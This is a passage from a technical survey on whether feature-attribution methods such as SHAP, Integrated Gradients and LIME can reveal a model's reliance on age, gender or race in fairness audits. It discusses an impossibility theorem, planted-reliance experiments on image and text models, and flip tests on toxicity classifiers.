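This null hypothesis is local, in Raskutti and colleagues' terminology. A model that never uses age satisfies it for every applicant, but a model that satisfies it for one applicant may still use age for others.

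Every such rule has a lowest detection rate over all models that respond to the feature near the input, and a lowest specificity over all models that do not. The theorem shows that, if the class of models is rich enough, these two rates add up to at most 1. Random guessing already reaches that limit, since an auditor who ignores the attributions and flags 70 percent of models at random has a detection rate of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

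### Why different models get the same attribution

The proof rests on the fact that completeness ties the attribution to the baseline, and the baseline depends on what the model does far from the applicant. Suppose that applicants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70, and consider four models that use at most age:

| Model | Score from age 35 to 45 | Score at other ages | Average score | Attribution of age at 40 |
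|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 throughout | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 throughout | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | Falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | Falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

All four models give the 40-year-old a score of 0.7. Around that age, the score falls by 0.04 per additional year in C and D and stays constant in A and B. The attribution groups A with D and B with C, but this question requires separating C and D from A and B. An auditor who flags any attribution above 0.1 would be right to flag C and clear A, but would miss D and wrongly flag B.

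No rule based only on attributions can distinguish model A from model D. The two models have the same attributions, so any such rule that flags D with probability p also flags A with probability p. Its detection rate on D is p and its specificity on A is 1 − p, which add up to 1. Over all models, the worst-case detection rate and worst-case specificity therefore add up to at most 1.

By linearity, adding contributions from income and savings to the score does not change age's attribution, so the argument works with any number of features. It also works for Integrated Gradients. With a 20-year-old as the reference input, age's attribution is 0 for A and D and 0.25 for B and C. The abrupt jumps at 35 and 45 simplify the arithmetic, but very steep slopes would also work.

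The class is therefore "rich enough" if it contains models that behave identically near the input but differ far from it, or the reverse. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

The direction of the effect is just as hard to infer. If the score in C rose from 0.5 to 0.9 instead of falling, age's attribution would still be 0.2. This matters for recourse, which is advice on what people could change to get a better decision. A refused applicant whose income has a large negative attribution may gain nothing from a modest raise, because the attribution compares their income with everyone else's rather than with a slightly higher one.

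### Do trained networks behave like this?

Even if a lender's model is nowhere near the worst case, an attribution can easily have the wrong sign. Suppose that between the reference input and the actual one, the output follows three straight stretches of equal length, each equally likely to rise or fall at the same rate. Integrated Gradients gives the net change, which has the opposite sign to the slope at the actual input only if the first two stretches both run opposite to the last. The probability of this is one in four. With five stretches it is 5/16, and it approaches one half as the number of stretches grows.

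Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on neural networks trained on tabular and image data, comparing the methods' attributions with how the networks responded to changes in the features. An attribution is a number, so the verdict depends on the auditor's threshold. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient gives a curve. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, where the two rates are equal.

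SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to the diagonal, where the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. At any threshold on the diagonal, the predictive value of a flag is π, the share of all predictions with reliance, so the flag gives an auditor no information about whether a prediction involves reliance.

Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input) and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images. The advantage of gradients is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that the plain gradient can succeed where SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail. In the table above, the slope at age 40 is 0 for A and B and −0.04 for C and D, which correctly separates the two pairs.

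But the slope describes a single point. A decision tree's score changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradients are useless for it.

The experiments are better evidence about practice than the theorem is, because nobody designed these networks to mislead. But the experiments still differ from a typical bias audit. The models were all neural networks, and the researchers left out categorical features, which most datasets use to record race and gender.

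### Linear and nearly linear models

The theorem does not apply to linear models because they have the same slope everywhere, so changing one far from an applicant also changes it nearby. Age's interventional value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's age and the average age, so dividing by that difference recovers the weight. This fails only for an applicant of exactly average age, for whom age's attribution is zero whatever its weight.

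Taimeskhanov and Garreau study smooth models between this case and the flexible models of the theorem. They show that if an attribution method is complete and linear and gives zero to unused features, each attribution equals the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes in the model also change the attributions only modestly, the remainder is at most a multiple of the model's greatest curvature.

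With one feature and a single reference input, the attribution divided by the distance from the reference differs from the slope at the input by at most half the maximum curvature times that distance. Suppose the reference age is 20, the applicant is 40 and age has an attribution of 0.2, an average of 0.01 per year. If the slope changes by at most 0.0002 per year of age, the slope at 40 is between 0.008 and 0.012. If it can change by ten times as much, the slope at 40 could be anything from −0.01 to 0.03, so the auditor cannot tell whether it is positive or negative.

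An auditor can use attributions on the log-odds scale to draw conclusions about a logistic regression's reliance on a feature. To draw the same conclusions about a neural network, the auditor would also need a bound on the network's curvature, which attributions do not provide.

### Does the theorem apply to gender?

The theorem concerns small changes in features that have more than a few values, such as age and income, so it does not cover a binary gender column.

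The proof fails for such a column because the column has no distant values at which the model could be adjusted. Suppose a score adds a contribution from gender to contributions from other features. A woman's attribution for gender is her gender contribution minus the average gender contribution across applicants. If half of the applicants are women, this is half of the amount by which flipping her gender entry would change the score. If 20 percent are women, it is 80 percent of that amount. In either case, the attribution is zero if and only if the flip has no effect.

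Interactions between features remove this guarantee. In the bank's score above, the woman who owned a home had an attribution of 0 for gender and 0.1 for home ownership, although gender decided her outcome. A different model, which scores every home owner 0.6 and everyone else 0.4, never uses gender but gives her the same score and the same two attributions. Any rule based on her attributions treats the two models alike, so its detection rate and specificity on this pair again add up to 1. A similar limit therefore holds for SHAP with a binary feature if the models can contain interactions and the auditor looks at only one prediction.

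Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) prove in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that there are arbitrarily many classifiers with only yes-or-no features whose SHAP scores mislead. In their two-feature example from the previous section, the only feature that matters at the input being explained has a score of 0. The example belongs to a family controlled by a number α, in which flipping that feature changes the output by 2α. Since α can be any size, a feature with a score of 0 can have an arbitrarily large effect on the output.

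Similar failures occur in models whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate, and in models that are as smooth as one likes, so requiring a smooth model is not enough to make its SHAP scores trustworthy. But the existence of arbitrarily many models with misleading scores does not establish what share of the models that lenders or employers would actually train have this problem.

### What attributions for the whole population can establish

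The negative results concern a single prediction. If the auditor has interventional values for enough different inputs, some positive results become available.

An unused feature gets an interventional value of exactly zero, so a nonzero value, apart from estimation error, proves that the model relies directly on the feature for some combination of inputs, though possibly an unrealistic one. In the other direction, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a guarantee for values of zero on shuffled data. It does not require continuous features, so it covers gender. The home-owning woman's attributions are the same in both bank models, but the other applicants' attributions differ between the models.

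An audit usually finds that a feature's average attribution is small, not exactly zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a bound for this case. Suppose a model has d features and its score lies between 0 and 1. If one feature's mean absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is at most ε, then some model without that feature approximates the score with a mean squared error below d²ε. They proved a similar bound for KernelSHAP, with an additional term for its sampling error.

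The guarantee is weak for attributions of the size auditors usually see. With ten features and a mean attribution of 0.001, the bound on the mean squared error is 0.1, which allows a typical difference of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. To guarantee a typical difference below 0.1, the mean attribution must be at most 0.0001. A low rank doesn't ensure such a small value, since gender could rank eleventh of twenty features and still have a mean attribution hundreds of times too large for the theorem to guarantee a small difference.

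### Would different axioms help?

Axioms are the formal properties, such as completeness, that researchers require of an attribution method. The impossibility theorem shows that a method with two of these properties, completeness and linearity, can fail to answer a particular question. Caraker and colleagues misread the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

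They extend their result to fairness audits by considering retraining. Their example is a proxy for a protected attribute, such as zip code, that is collinear with a legitimate feature, such as income. Because the two features are interchangeable, retraining can swap them in the ranking, so they conclude that an audit of the proxy is as reliable as a coin flip. For three protected attributes with one unstable proxy each, they put the chance of getting all three right at one in eight, which assumes that the three outcomes are independent.

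This conclusion is too strong for an audit of one fixed model. If zip code ranks third in one trained model and eighth in another, both rankings may be correct, because the second model may rely on it less. The coin flip is a problem for an auditor who examines one training run and applies the verdict to the next, which could easily happen when a lender retrains its model every few months.

To address problems with axiomatic methods, Taimeskhanov and Garreau still require linearity but no longer require completeness or zero attribution for unused features. They first define attributions for simple models that output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it, then build other models by adding these together. In one version of their method, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature is held at the applicant's value.

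This version does not solve the auditor's problem, because age at 40 would get an attribution of 0.7 in all four models in the table above, and the attribution would no longer distinguish any of them. If the input also included gender, which none of the models uses, its attribution would be the model's average output (0.5 or 0.7) instead of zero.

Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This holds if the auditor wants only an "explanation". But an auditor can also ask whether a score changes when the age entry moves from 40 to 45, and the correct answer to that question does not depend on the choice of axioms.

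### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question in this concrete way and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

Suppose an auditor wants to know, for each of ten features, what share of small random changes alters the decision on one applicant. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,200 random changes per feature, or 12,000 model runs in total, are enough to estimate all ten shares to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Computing exact interventional SHAP values by brute force for the same applicant takes 102,400 runs if 100 background applicants are used to fill in the missing values for each of the 1,024 subsets of features.

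Repeated querying can also fail, because random changes can miss a response confined to a narrow range of values. It requires running the model on inputs the auditor chooses, as do SHAP and LIME. A binary gender entry has only one other value, so one additional run, the flip test, is enough to determine whether the entry affects that applicant's score.

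## Experiments on models whose reliance is known

Experiments with planted reliance are a way to find out how often attributions mislead about models that developers train in the ordinary way, which neither the impossibility theorem nor the small worked models show. The experimenters train one model that has to use a signal and another that does not, check from each model's behavior whether it uses the signal, and then see whether they can use the explanations to tell the two apart.

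### Making sure that a model uses the signal

A model may not use a signal that predicts the outcome perfectly if it can get the answer another way. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier experiment. Its pictures showed dogs on one background and birds on another, so a network trained on them could do well using the background, the animal, or both. The designers assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background, but nobody knew which of these the network used.

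Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by weakening the link between the label and every other feature. They keep each label with probability r, flip it otherwise, and then add the signal according to the new label. A model that ignores the signal then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). The same procedure would work on a table of loans. Suppose a researcher keeps each repayment label with probability 0.7 and fills in the gender column to match the new labels. Without gender, a model's expected accuracy is at most 70 percent, so a model that reaches 85 percent on a large test set must be using it.

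In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments, then tested whether models relied on them, using texts in which only the planted words predicted the label. Models trained on data containing the planted words classified at least 99.7 percent of these texts correctly, while models trained on the original data classified 50 percent correctly, which is chance. Both kinds of model were about equally accurate on ordinary texts, so an auditor who looked only at that accuracy would have no reason to suspect either.

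### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set the pattern for comparing the explanations of models that rely on a particular signal with those of models that do not. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand radiographs, to classify knee radiographs, and to recognise dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the training images for one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a striped pattern, or a blurred background. For example, the tag appeared on hand radiographs of children who had not reached puberty.

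They measured reliance with a "spurious score", the share of images that the model moved to the signal's class when the signal was added. They used only images that lacked the signal and that the model had not already assigned to that class. This works like a flip test and does not depend on any explanation method. They counted a model as reliant if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

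They then produced heatmaps showing each pixel's attribution, using plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network). They compared pairs of heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

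The comparisons correspond to different situations an auditor might face. For an auditor who already suspects the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared a reliant model's heatmap for a tagged image with the ideal one, which highlights only the tag. For an auditor who does not know about the tag and has only untagged images, they compared the heatmaps of reliant and normal models on those images. To test for false alarms, they compared the two models' heatmaps for tagged images, and also compared the normal model's heatmap with the reliant model's ideal heatmap. A high score on this last comparison means that the normal model's heatmap highlights the tag although the model ignores it.

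The table gives the similarity to the ideal heatmap for tagged images.

| Method | Bone age, reliant | Bone age, normal | Knee, reliant | Knee, normal | Dog breeds, reliant | Dog breeds, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
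| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Scores range from 0.47 to 0.88 for reliant models and from 0.41 to 0.81 for models that ignored the tag, so the two ranges largely overlap. The reliant model scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, but the average difference over all 12 is only 0.08. The exception is plain gradients on dog breeds, where the normal model's heatmap is closer to the ideal. A fixed cutoff would not help much either. An auditor who flagged every average above 0.7 would catch six of the twelve reliant cases and wrongly flag four of the twelve normal ones.

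Adebayo and colleagues found that reliance on the blur was harder to detect, and all four methods did poorly at it even when the user knew what to look for. They also tested TCAV, which measures how far a network's output depends on a concept that the user names in advance. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripe but not on the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

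On images without the tag, the heatmaps of reliant and normal models had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal a signal that the user does not know about, and a separate study with 200 participants supported this conclusion. The similarity scores alone are weaker support. By their own rule of thumb, 0.35 is weak similarity, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. The comparison lacks a baseline, which would be the similarity between two normal models trained from different starting points. If that is also about 0.35, the difference is no sign of reliance, but if it is 0.9, the heatmaps contain a clue that people fail to use.

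*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training pictures. When the network misclassified a picture without the patch, the popular heatmap method Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. The missing patch caused the error, but a heatmap cannot highlight something that is not in the picture. This difficulty does not arise for a gender column, because every applicant has an entry in it and the auditor knows where to look. It could easily arise for proxies that nobody has thought of.

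### What a similarity score can show

SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure across two whole pictures. It does not measure whether the tag received the largest attribution, so it cannot be converted into a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for a top-k list. For example, a similarity of 0.76 for a normal model does not mean that the method raises a false alarm 76 percent of the time.

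It is also hard to tell how much similarity a given score represents. Adebayo and colleagues estimated that two images of random noise have a similarity below 0.00023, which would make 0.4 a substantial resemblance. But Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the same measures to heatmaps of pure noise, which scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal heatmap, compared with 1.000 for a perfect explanation. This discrepancy is probably because the SSIM formula contains small constants that push the score towards 1 when both images have little contrast relative to the range of values the analyst has specified. The same pair of heatmaps can then score high or low depending on how the analyst scales them.

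Some of the attribution that the tag received in normal models may also have been correct. The spurious score counts only changes of predicted class, so a model can respond to the tag and still count as normal, as long as the response rarely changes the prediction to the tag's class. Adebayo and colleagues' result is still a reason to treat a highlighted tag as poor evidence of strong reliance, but it overstates the false alarms if "reliance" means any change in output.

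It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to demographic columns. A radiograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and a tag with sharp edges may receive attribution in any network that responds to edges. A loan application may have only 20 features, and the word "female" in one of them has no such visual feature to set it apart from the entry beside it. Adebayo and colleagues restrict their conclusions to networks trained on images.

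### Can a second classifier tell the models apart?

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a measure of how accurately a second classifier can tell from a single explanation whether it came from a reliant or a non-reliant model. For each planted artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 models of each kind to recognise shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30, using new images. Its accuracy is called the Explainer Divergence Score. An explanation method that conveys nothing about reliance would score 0.5, and heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.51.

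The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients on two image datasets, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered solid objects). The columns marked "unrelated" cover only images without the artefact, from classes in which the experimenters had never planted it.

| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
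| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These results are much better than one would expect from Adebayo and colleagues' figures. The two kinds of model were equally common, so the accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the specificity, and an accuracy of 0.72 means these two rates add up to about 1.43. The sum can exceed the impossibility theorem's limit of 1 because that limit applies to the worst models in a rich class, and these models came from ordinary training.

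Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps for unrelated images that would alert a person, yet the second classifier used these heatmaps to identify the reliant models almost perfectly on 3dshapes. Planting an artefact in one class apparently changes how the network processes the other classes too.

An auditor cannot simply adopt this method. The second classifier had learned from 140 models whose reliance was known, all trained on the same task and with the same artefact. A bank's auditor usually has one model and no labelled examples. The heatmaps contain information about reliance, but a person reading a list of top features cannot see most of it. If the second classifier's detection rate and specificity are both 0.72 and one model in ten is reliant, only about 22 percent of the models it flags will be reliant. Combining many heatmaps from the same model should improve this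 figure, though errors on one model's heatmaps may well be correlated.

### Does the signal reach the top of the list?

Bastings and colleagues used a measure closer to what auditors report. They ranked the words in each text by attribution and calculated the share of planted words that ranked at the top. This is the share of predictions in which the planted word ranks first or, when two words were planted, the average share of the pair in the first two places. They also recorded how far down the ranking they had to go to find all the planted words.

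They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single made-up word determined the label. In another, the word determined the label only if a second made-up word was also present. In the third, the order of two words determined the label, and neither word was informative alone. They also inserted single words from the two-word shortcuts into some ordinary texts, without changing the labels, to stop the models from treating the made-up words as a sign of an artificial text.

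Some of the most popular versions of the explanation methods did poorly even on the simple shortcuts, while a method that other researchers had dismissed as too simplistic did remarkably well for BERT, a widely used language model. The details of the calculation mattered greatly. Bastings and colleagues tested six versions of plain gradients, two of gradient times input and eight of Integrated Gradients, which differ, for example, in whether they explain the probability or the log-odds. In one film review, the name "eastwood" received the highest score of any word under a version of plain gradients, a middling score under Integrated Gradients and the lowest under both LIME and gradient times input. An auditor testing whether a classifier reacts to names could therefore report the name as the most or the least important word, depending on the method.

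Both of their measures are detection rates. They cover only models that use the planted words, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare them with.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of birds after reassigning the labels at random, so that only a planted artefact, such as a watermark, a blur or a change of hue, could help. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy. With 200 test images, the chance of doing that by guessing is less than one in 10⁴³, so these networks must have used the artefact. A correct explanation would therefore have put nearly all its attribution on the part of the picture where the artefact could appear. None of the five methods tested did so consistently. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69 percent in regions that covered 40 percent of the picture, where a random heatmap would have put 40 percent.

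Zhou and colleagues count the whole region where any version of the signal could appear as correct to highlight, including places where it is absent from a given picture. A network may legitimately infer one class from the lack of a watermark, in which case an explanation that highlights the empty corner is correct. Gender columns raise the same issue in a simpler form, since a model that adds points for "male" can be equivalent to one that subtracts them for "female".

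### Planted reliance on race and gender

No published experiment appears to plant reliance on race or gender in some tabular classifiers but not others and report how often the attribute enters the top-k list in each set of classifiers. Such an experiment would directly measure what auditors assume, but existing experiments cover only parts of it.

*SHLIME* (2025) repeats an earlier test, on COMPAS and other data, in which LIME and SHAP both ranked the sensitive feature first in an openly biased classifier. Classifiers built to hide the bias, however, could make the explanations point to unrelated features instead. Strong, undisguised reliance is the easiest kind to detect from a list of top features, so success on the openly biased classifier is little evidence that a list would detect a modest effect of gender, or one limited to some applicants. It also provides no evidence about false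 alarms.

Ferrara simulated two versions of a tabular dataset. Both included a proxy, a feature correlated with the protected attribute, but the outcome depended on it only in the first version. Only a model trained on that version learns to use the proxy. Checks on the input data alone raised false alarms because the correlation is present in both versions. Ferrara then trained a second classifier, called an inspector, to predict the protected attribute from the model's attributions, and this correctly distinguished the two cases. The inspector gave more stable results with SHAP than with LIME. Like Cardozo and colleagues' classifier, it uses all the attributions at once, regardless of which features rank highest, so its success doesn't support a top-k rule.

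*Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) uses a related design with ten features. Five affect the outcome, and two of those five are correlated with the protected attribute. The paper scores each feature's effect on the fairness and accuracy of a random forest. The fairness scores are meant to measure outcome disparity, and the paper notes that they vary more for classifiers than for models that predict a number, probably because a small change in input can push a case across the decision boundary.

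*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) tests sensitive attributes more directly, by varying the strength of planted reliance in networks trained on celebrity faces and chest X-rays. The training data contained between 25 and 2,500 examples that broke the link between the outcome and the sensitive attribute, and the data was balanced at 2,500. The model trained on balanced data did far better on its worst-served group. A correlation computed from attribution maps was also much lower for that model, so in this experiment the attributions reflected the change in reliance across the dataset.

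The same experiment shows that auditors cannot treat a simple classifier's success at reading the sensitive attribute from a network's internal features as evidence that the network relies on it. On the faces, a classifier trained to do this scored 0.982 for the most biased network and 0.972 for the balanced one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both networks contained information about the attribute, whether or not they used it for the task.

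Bias mitigation also changes attribution rankings more in some models than in others. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares SHAP rankings before and after mitigation on two medical datasets and COMPAS. The rankings barely changed for logistic regression, with rank correlations of 0.95 or 0.96. For neural networks, the correlations were 0.61, 0.67 and 0.91. Nobody built a known reliance into these models, so the results cannot show which rankings were correct. Still, an auditor should not expect successful mitigation to be visible in the ranking.

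*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on artificial tables with known answers and found that none was best under all conditions. An auditor therefore cannot fill these gaps in the evidence with a detection rate measured on another type of model and data.

### Are explanations less accurate for some groups?

A good average detection rate could hide a lower rate for one group. If a method detects 90 percent of the cases of reliance among men and 70 percent among women, and women make up a fifth of all cases, the overall rate is 86 percent. No study seems to have measured detection rates for a sensitive attribute by group, but several have compared other aspects of explanation quality across groups.

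Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity, which is how closely the simple model behind an explanation reproduces the classifier's output. They used data on incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. When they used LIME to explain neural networks, the largest gap in fidelity between groups was 20.6 percentage points, between men and women in the income data. In the bar exam data, fidelity for the racial group with the lowest score was 21.4 points below the average. The gaps were much smaller for logistic regressions, at most 2.4 points between groups, which makes sense because LIME's own model is linear.

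For SHAP, the gap was always zero when the explanation included every feature. This is no reason to trust SHAP more, because completeness guarantees a gap of zero even if features get the wrong shares. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted the explanations to a subset of the features, as a top-k list does, gaps appeared for SHAP too.

They also proved that a gap in fidelity can distort a judgement about outcome disparity. Suppose a classifier approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, while the simple model that imitates it approves 55 and 50 percent. The imitation understates approvals by 5 points for men and overstates them by 10 points for women. These errors differ by 15 points, so the disparity shrinks by 15 points, from 20 to 5. An auditor who examined only the imitation would conclude that the classifier was nearly fair. This can happen even when average fidelity is high,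 if the remaining errors fall in opposite directions for the two groups.

Making the classifier itself fairer reduced the gaps but did not always remove them. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained a network on the bar exam data to hide race from an adversary, the disparity in its predictions fell from 14 to 9 points, and the fidelity gap of a decision tree imitating it fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. Forcing the disparity down to about 1 point produced a network that predicted a pass for more than 99 percent of candidates, which made it easy to explain equally well for every group but useless for prediction.

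#### Where the gaps come from

Gaps in explanation fidelity between groups are often attributed to minority groups having too few examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, lists this among the recurring causes, because a local approximation varies more where data are sparse. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this by simulation in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* and found only a small effect. When they raised the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 percent, LIME's fidelity gap stayed at 0.19 points for a network without the sensitive attribute. The gap did not exceed 1.6 points in any version of the test.

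What mattered most was whether the same feature had different effects in the two groups. In their simulation, a person's chance of a positive outcome is 0.9 if an index is at least zero and 0.1 otherwise. The index is

0.5C − L + 1.5AL + β(1 − A)L − 0.2,

where A is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged group, and L and C are other features. For the advantaged group the coefficient of L is therefore always 0.5, and for the disadvantaged group it is β − 1. At β = 1.5 these are equal. At β = 0.5 the disadvantaged group's coefficient is −0.5, and at β = −0.5 it is −1.5, so that a higher L helps one group and strongly hurts the other.

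As β fell from 0.5 to −0.5, the gap rose from 1.47 to 5.92 points for a network that had A as an input, and from 3.70 to 27.63 points for a network without A. Leaving out the sensitive attribute made the explanations much less equal. A plausible reason is that L was systematically higher in the advantaged group, so the network could largely reconstruct group membership from L and C together. It then had to switch between two opposite rules within a small range of L, and LIME's straight-line approximation fits such a switch poorly. If so, the explanation is worst when a network relies on proxies for an attribute that its developers removed.

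Real data partly contradicted the simulation. In the census income data, hours worked have different effects on men's and women's incomes, but the gap was slightly larger for the network that included gender (7.8 points) than for the one that excluded it (6.7). Sample size also mattered more than in the simulation. For one of the logistic regressions, the gap fell from 3.77 to 1.40 points as the share of men in the training data rose from 5 to 50 percent. Mhasawade and colleagues treated men as the disadvantaged group because their incomes were harder to predict. The strength of the effect is fixed in real data, so these figures do not test the simulation's main finding, that the gap grows with that strength. They do suggest that neither removing gender nor keeping it reliably produces equal explanations.

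#### Gender words in text

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, looked for similar differences in text, using five language models and six attribution methods. In two of their tasks, the model had to identify the gender in pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". A third task was to recognise stereotypes, and a fourth was to predict reoffending from COMPAS records rewritten as text. They scored each explanation on seven measures of faithfulness, complexity and robustness. One faithfulness measure is how far the model's confidence drops when they delete the words the explanation ranks highest.

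Male and female texts differed by a statistically significant amount in 72.4 percent of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent. In 54.8 percent of the combinations, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which conventionally counts as a small effect. All seven measures use the same explanations, so the 5,040 results are far from independent.

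The differences persisted when Dhaini and colleagues trained two of the models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentence pairs, and they infer that the explanation methods contribute to them. But a model trained on balanced data can still be unbalanced. For example, a network can identify gender by looking for female words and predicting "male" whenever it finds none. Its output then depends on "she" in one sentence but not on "he" in the other, so faithful explanations of the two sentences should differ. In the main experiments, all the attribution methods often favoured the same gender for a given model, which Dhaini and colleagues take as a sign that the model largely determines the direction of the difference. Testing whether the methods are at fault would require changing "he" and "she" separately in each sentence, recording how the output responds, and comparing the attributions with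 those responses.

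## Tests on text classifiers that react to identity terms

Hate speech classifiers often react to identity terms, words such as "Muslim" or "women" that name a social group. An auditor can run a flip test by changing the group a comment names, then compare the change in output with the identity term's attribution. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for thousands of comments. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that attributions can reveal unfair predictions.

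### Two scores for every comment

Wang and colleagues used two public datasets of online comments labelled for toxicity, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They chose comments that named one group by race (black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish), and left out those with slurs, because a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify the comments, and prompted three chat models (Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to do the same. They also applied standard debiasing techniques, such as adding training comments with the groups swapped, or instructing a chat model not to rely on stereotypes.

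Their individual unfairness score comes from a flip test. It is the difference between the model's probability for its predicted class and the average probability for that class when the comment names each of the other groups instead. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims an 80 percent probability of being toxic, but 60 percent when the comment names Christians and 50 percent when it names Jews. The average of the last two is 55 percent, so the score is 25 points. Changes in opposite directions can cancel, so the score would be zero if the other two probabilities were 70 and 90 percent.

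The reliance score is the attribution of the identity term or, if the comment contains several, the attribution with the largest absolute value. Wang and colleagues computed it with 16 variants of common explanation methods. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so gradient methods produce many attributions per word. The analyst has to combine these, either by taking their mean, which lets positive and negative values cancel, or by taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), which keeps the size but discards the sign.

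For each method, they calculated the correlation between the two scores separately for each combination of group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values. A method can therefore do well even if its high scores correlate with unfairness for one group and with fairness for another. The table gives some of the results for race in Civil Comments before any debiasing.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
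|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and L2 gradient scores did best on Qwen3-4B. The pattern was similar for the other groups, models and dataset, and in a smaller test on tweet sentiment. KernelSHAP did poorly on BERT and was almost uninformative on Qwen3-4B. Even the best correlations explain less than half of the variance (44 percent for a correlation of 0.66 and 10 percent for 0.32). Correlations were also lower in models where debiasing had left less unfairness to detect.

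This result supports using the size of an attribution, which is different from its rank. Wang and colleagues found that raw attributions worked better than normalised ones, and their reliance score does not depend on the identity term's rank among the words in the comment.

### A large gap and a weak correlation

Wang and colleagues took 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B on comments about race and turned the score into a decision by flagging the half with the largest L2 gradient scores. Unfairness averaged 5.02 points among the flagged predictions and 0.09 among the rest. But the correlation between the flag and unfairness was only 0.194, compared with 0.32 for the score itself.

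Both figures can be right if most predictions barely change in the flip test and a few change a lot. Suppose 5 percent of predictions shift by 50 points, the rest do not shift, and a method puts every shifting prediction in its top half. The average shift is then 5 points in the top half and 0 in the bottom half, but the correlation is only 0.23 because nine out of ten predictions in the top half are fair. The method has a detection rate of 100 percent and a predictive value of 10 percent, as these terms were used earlier for models.

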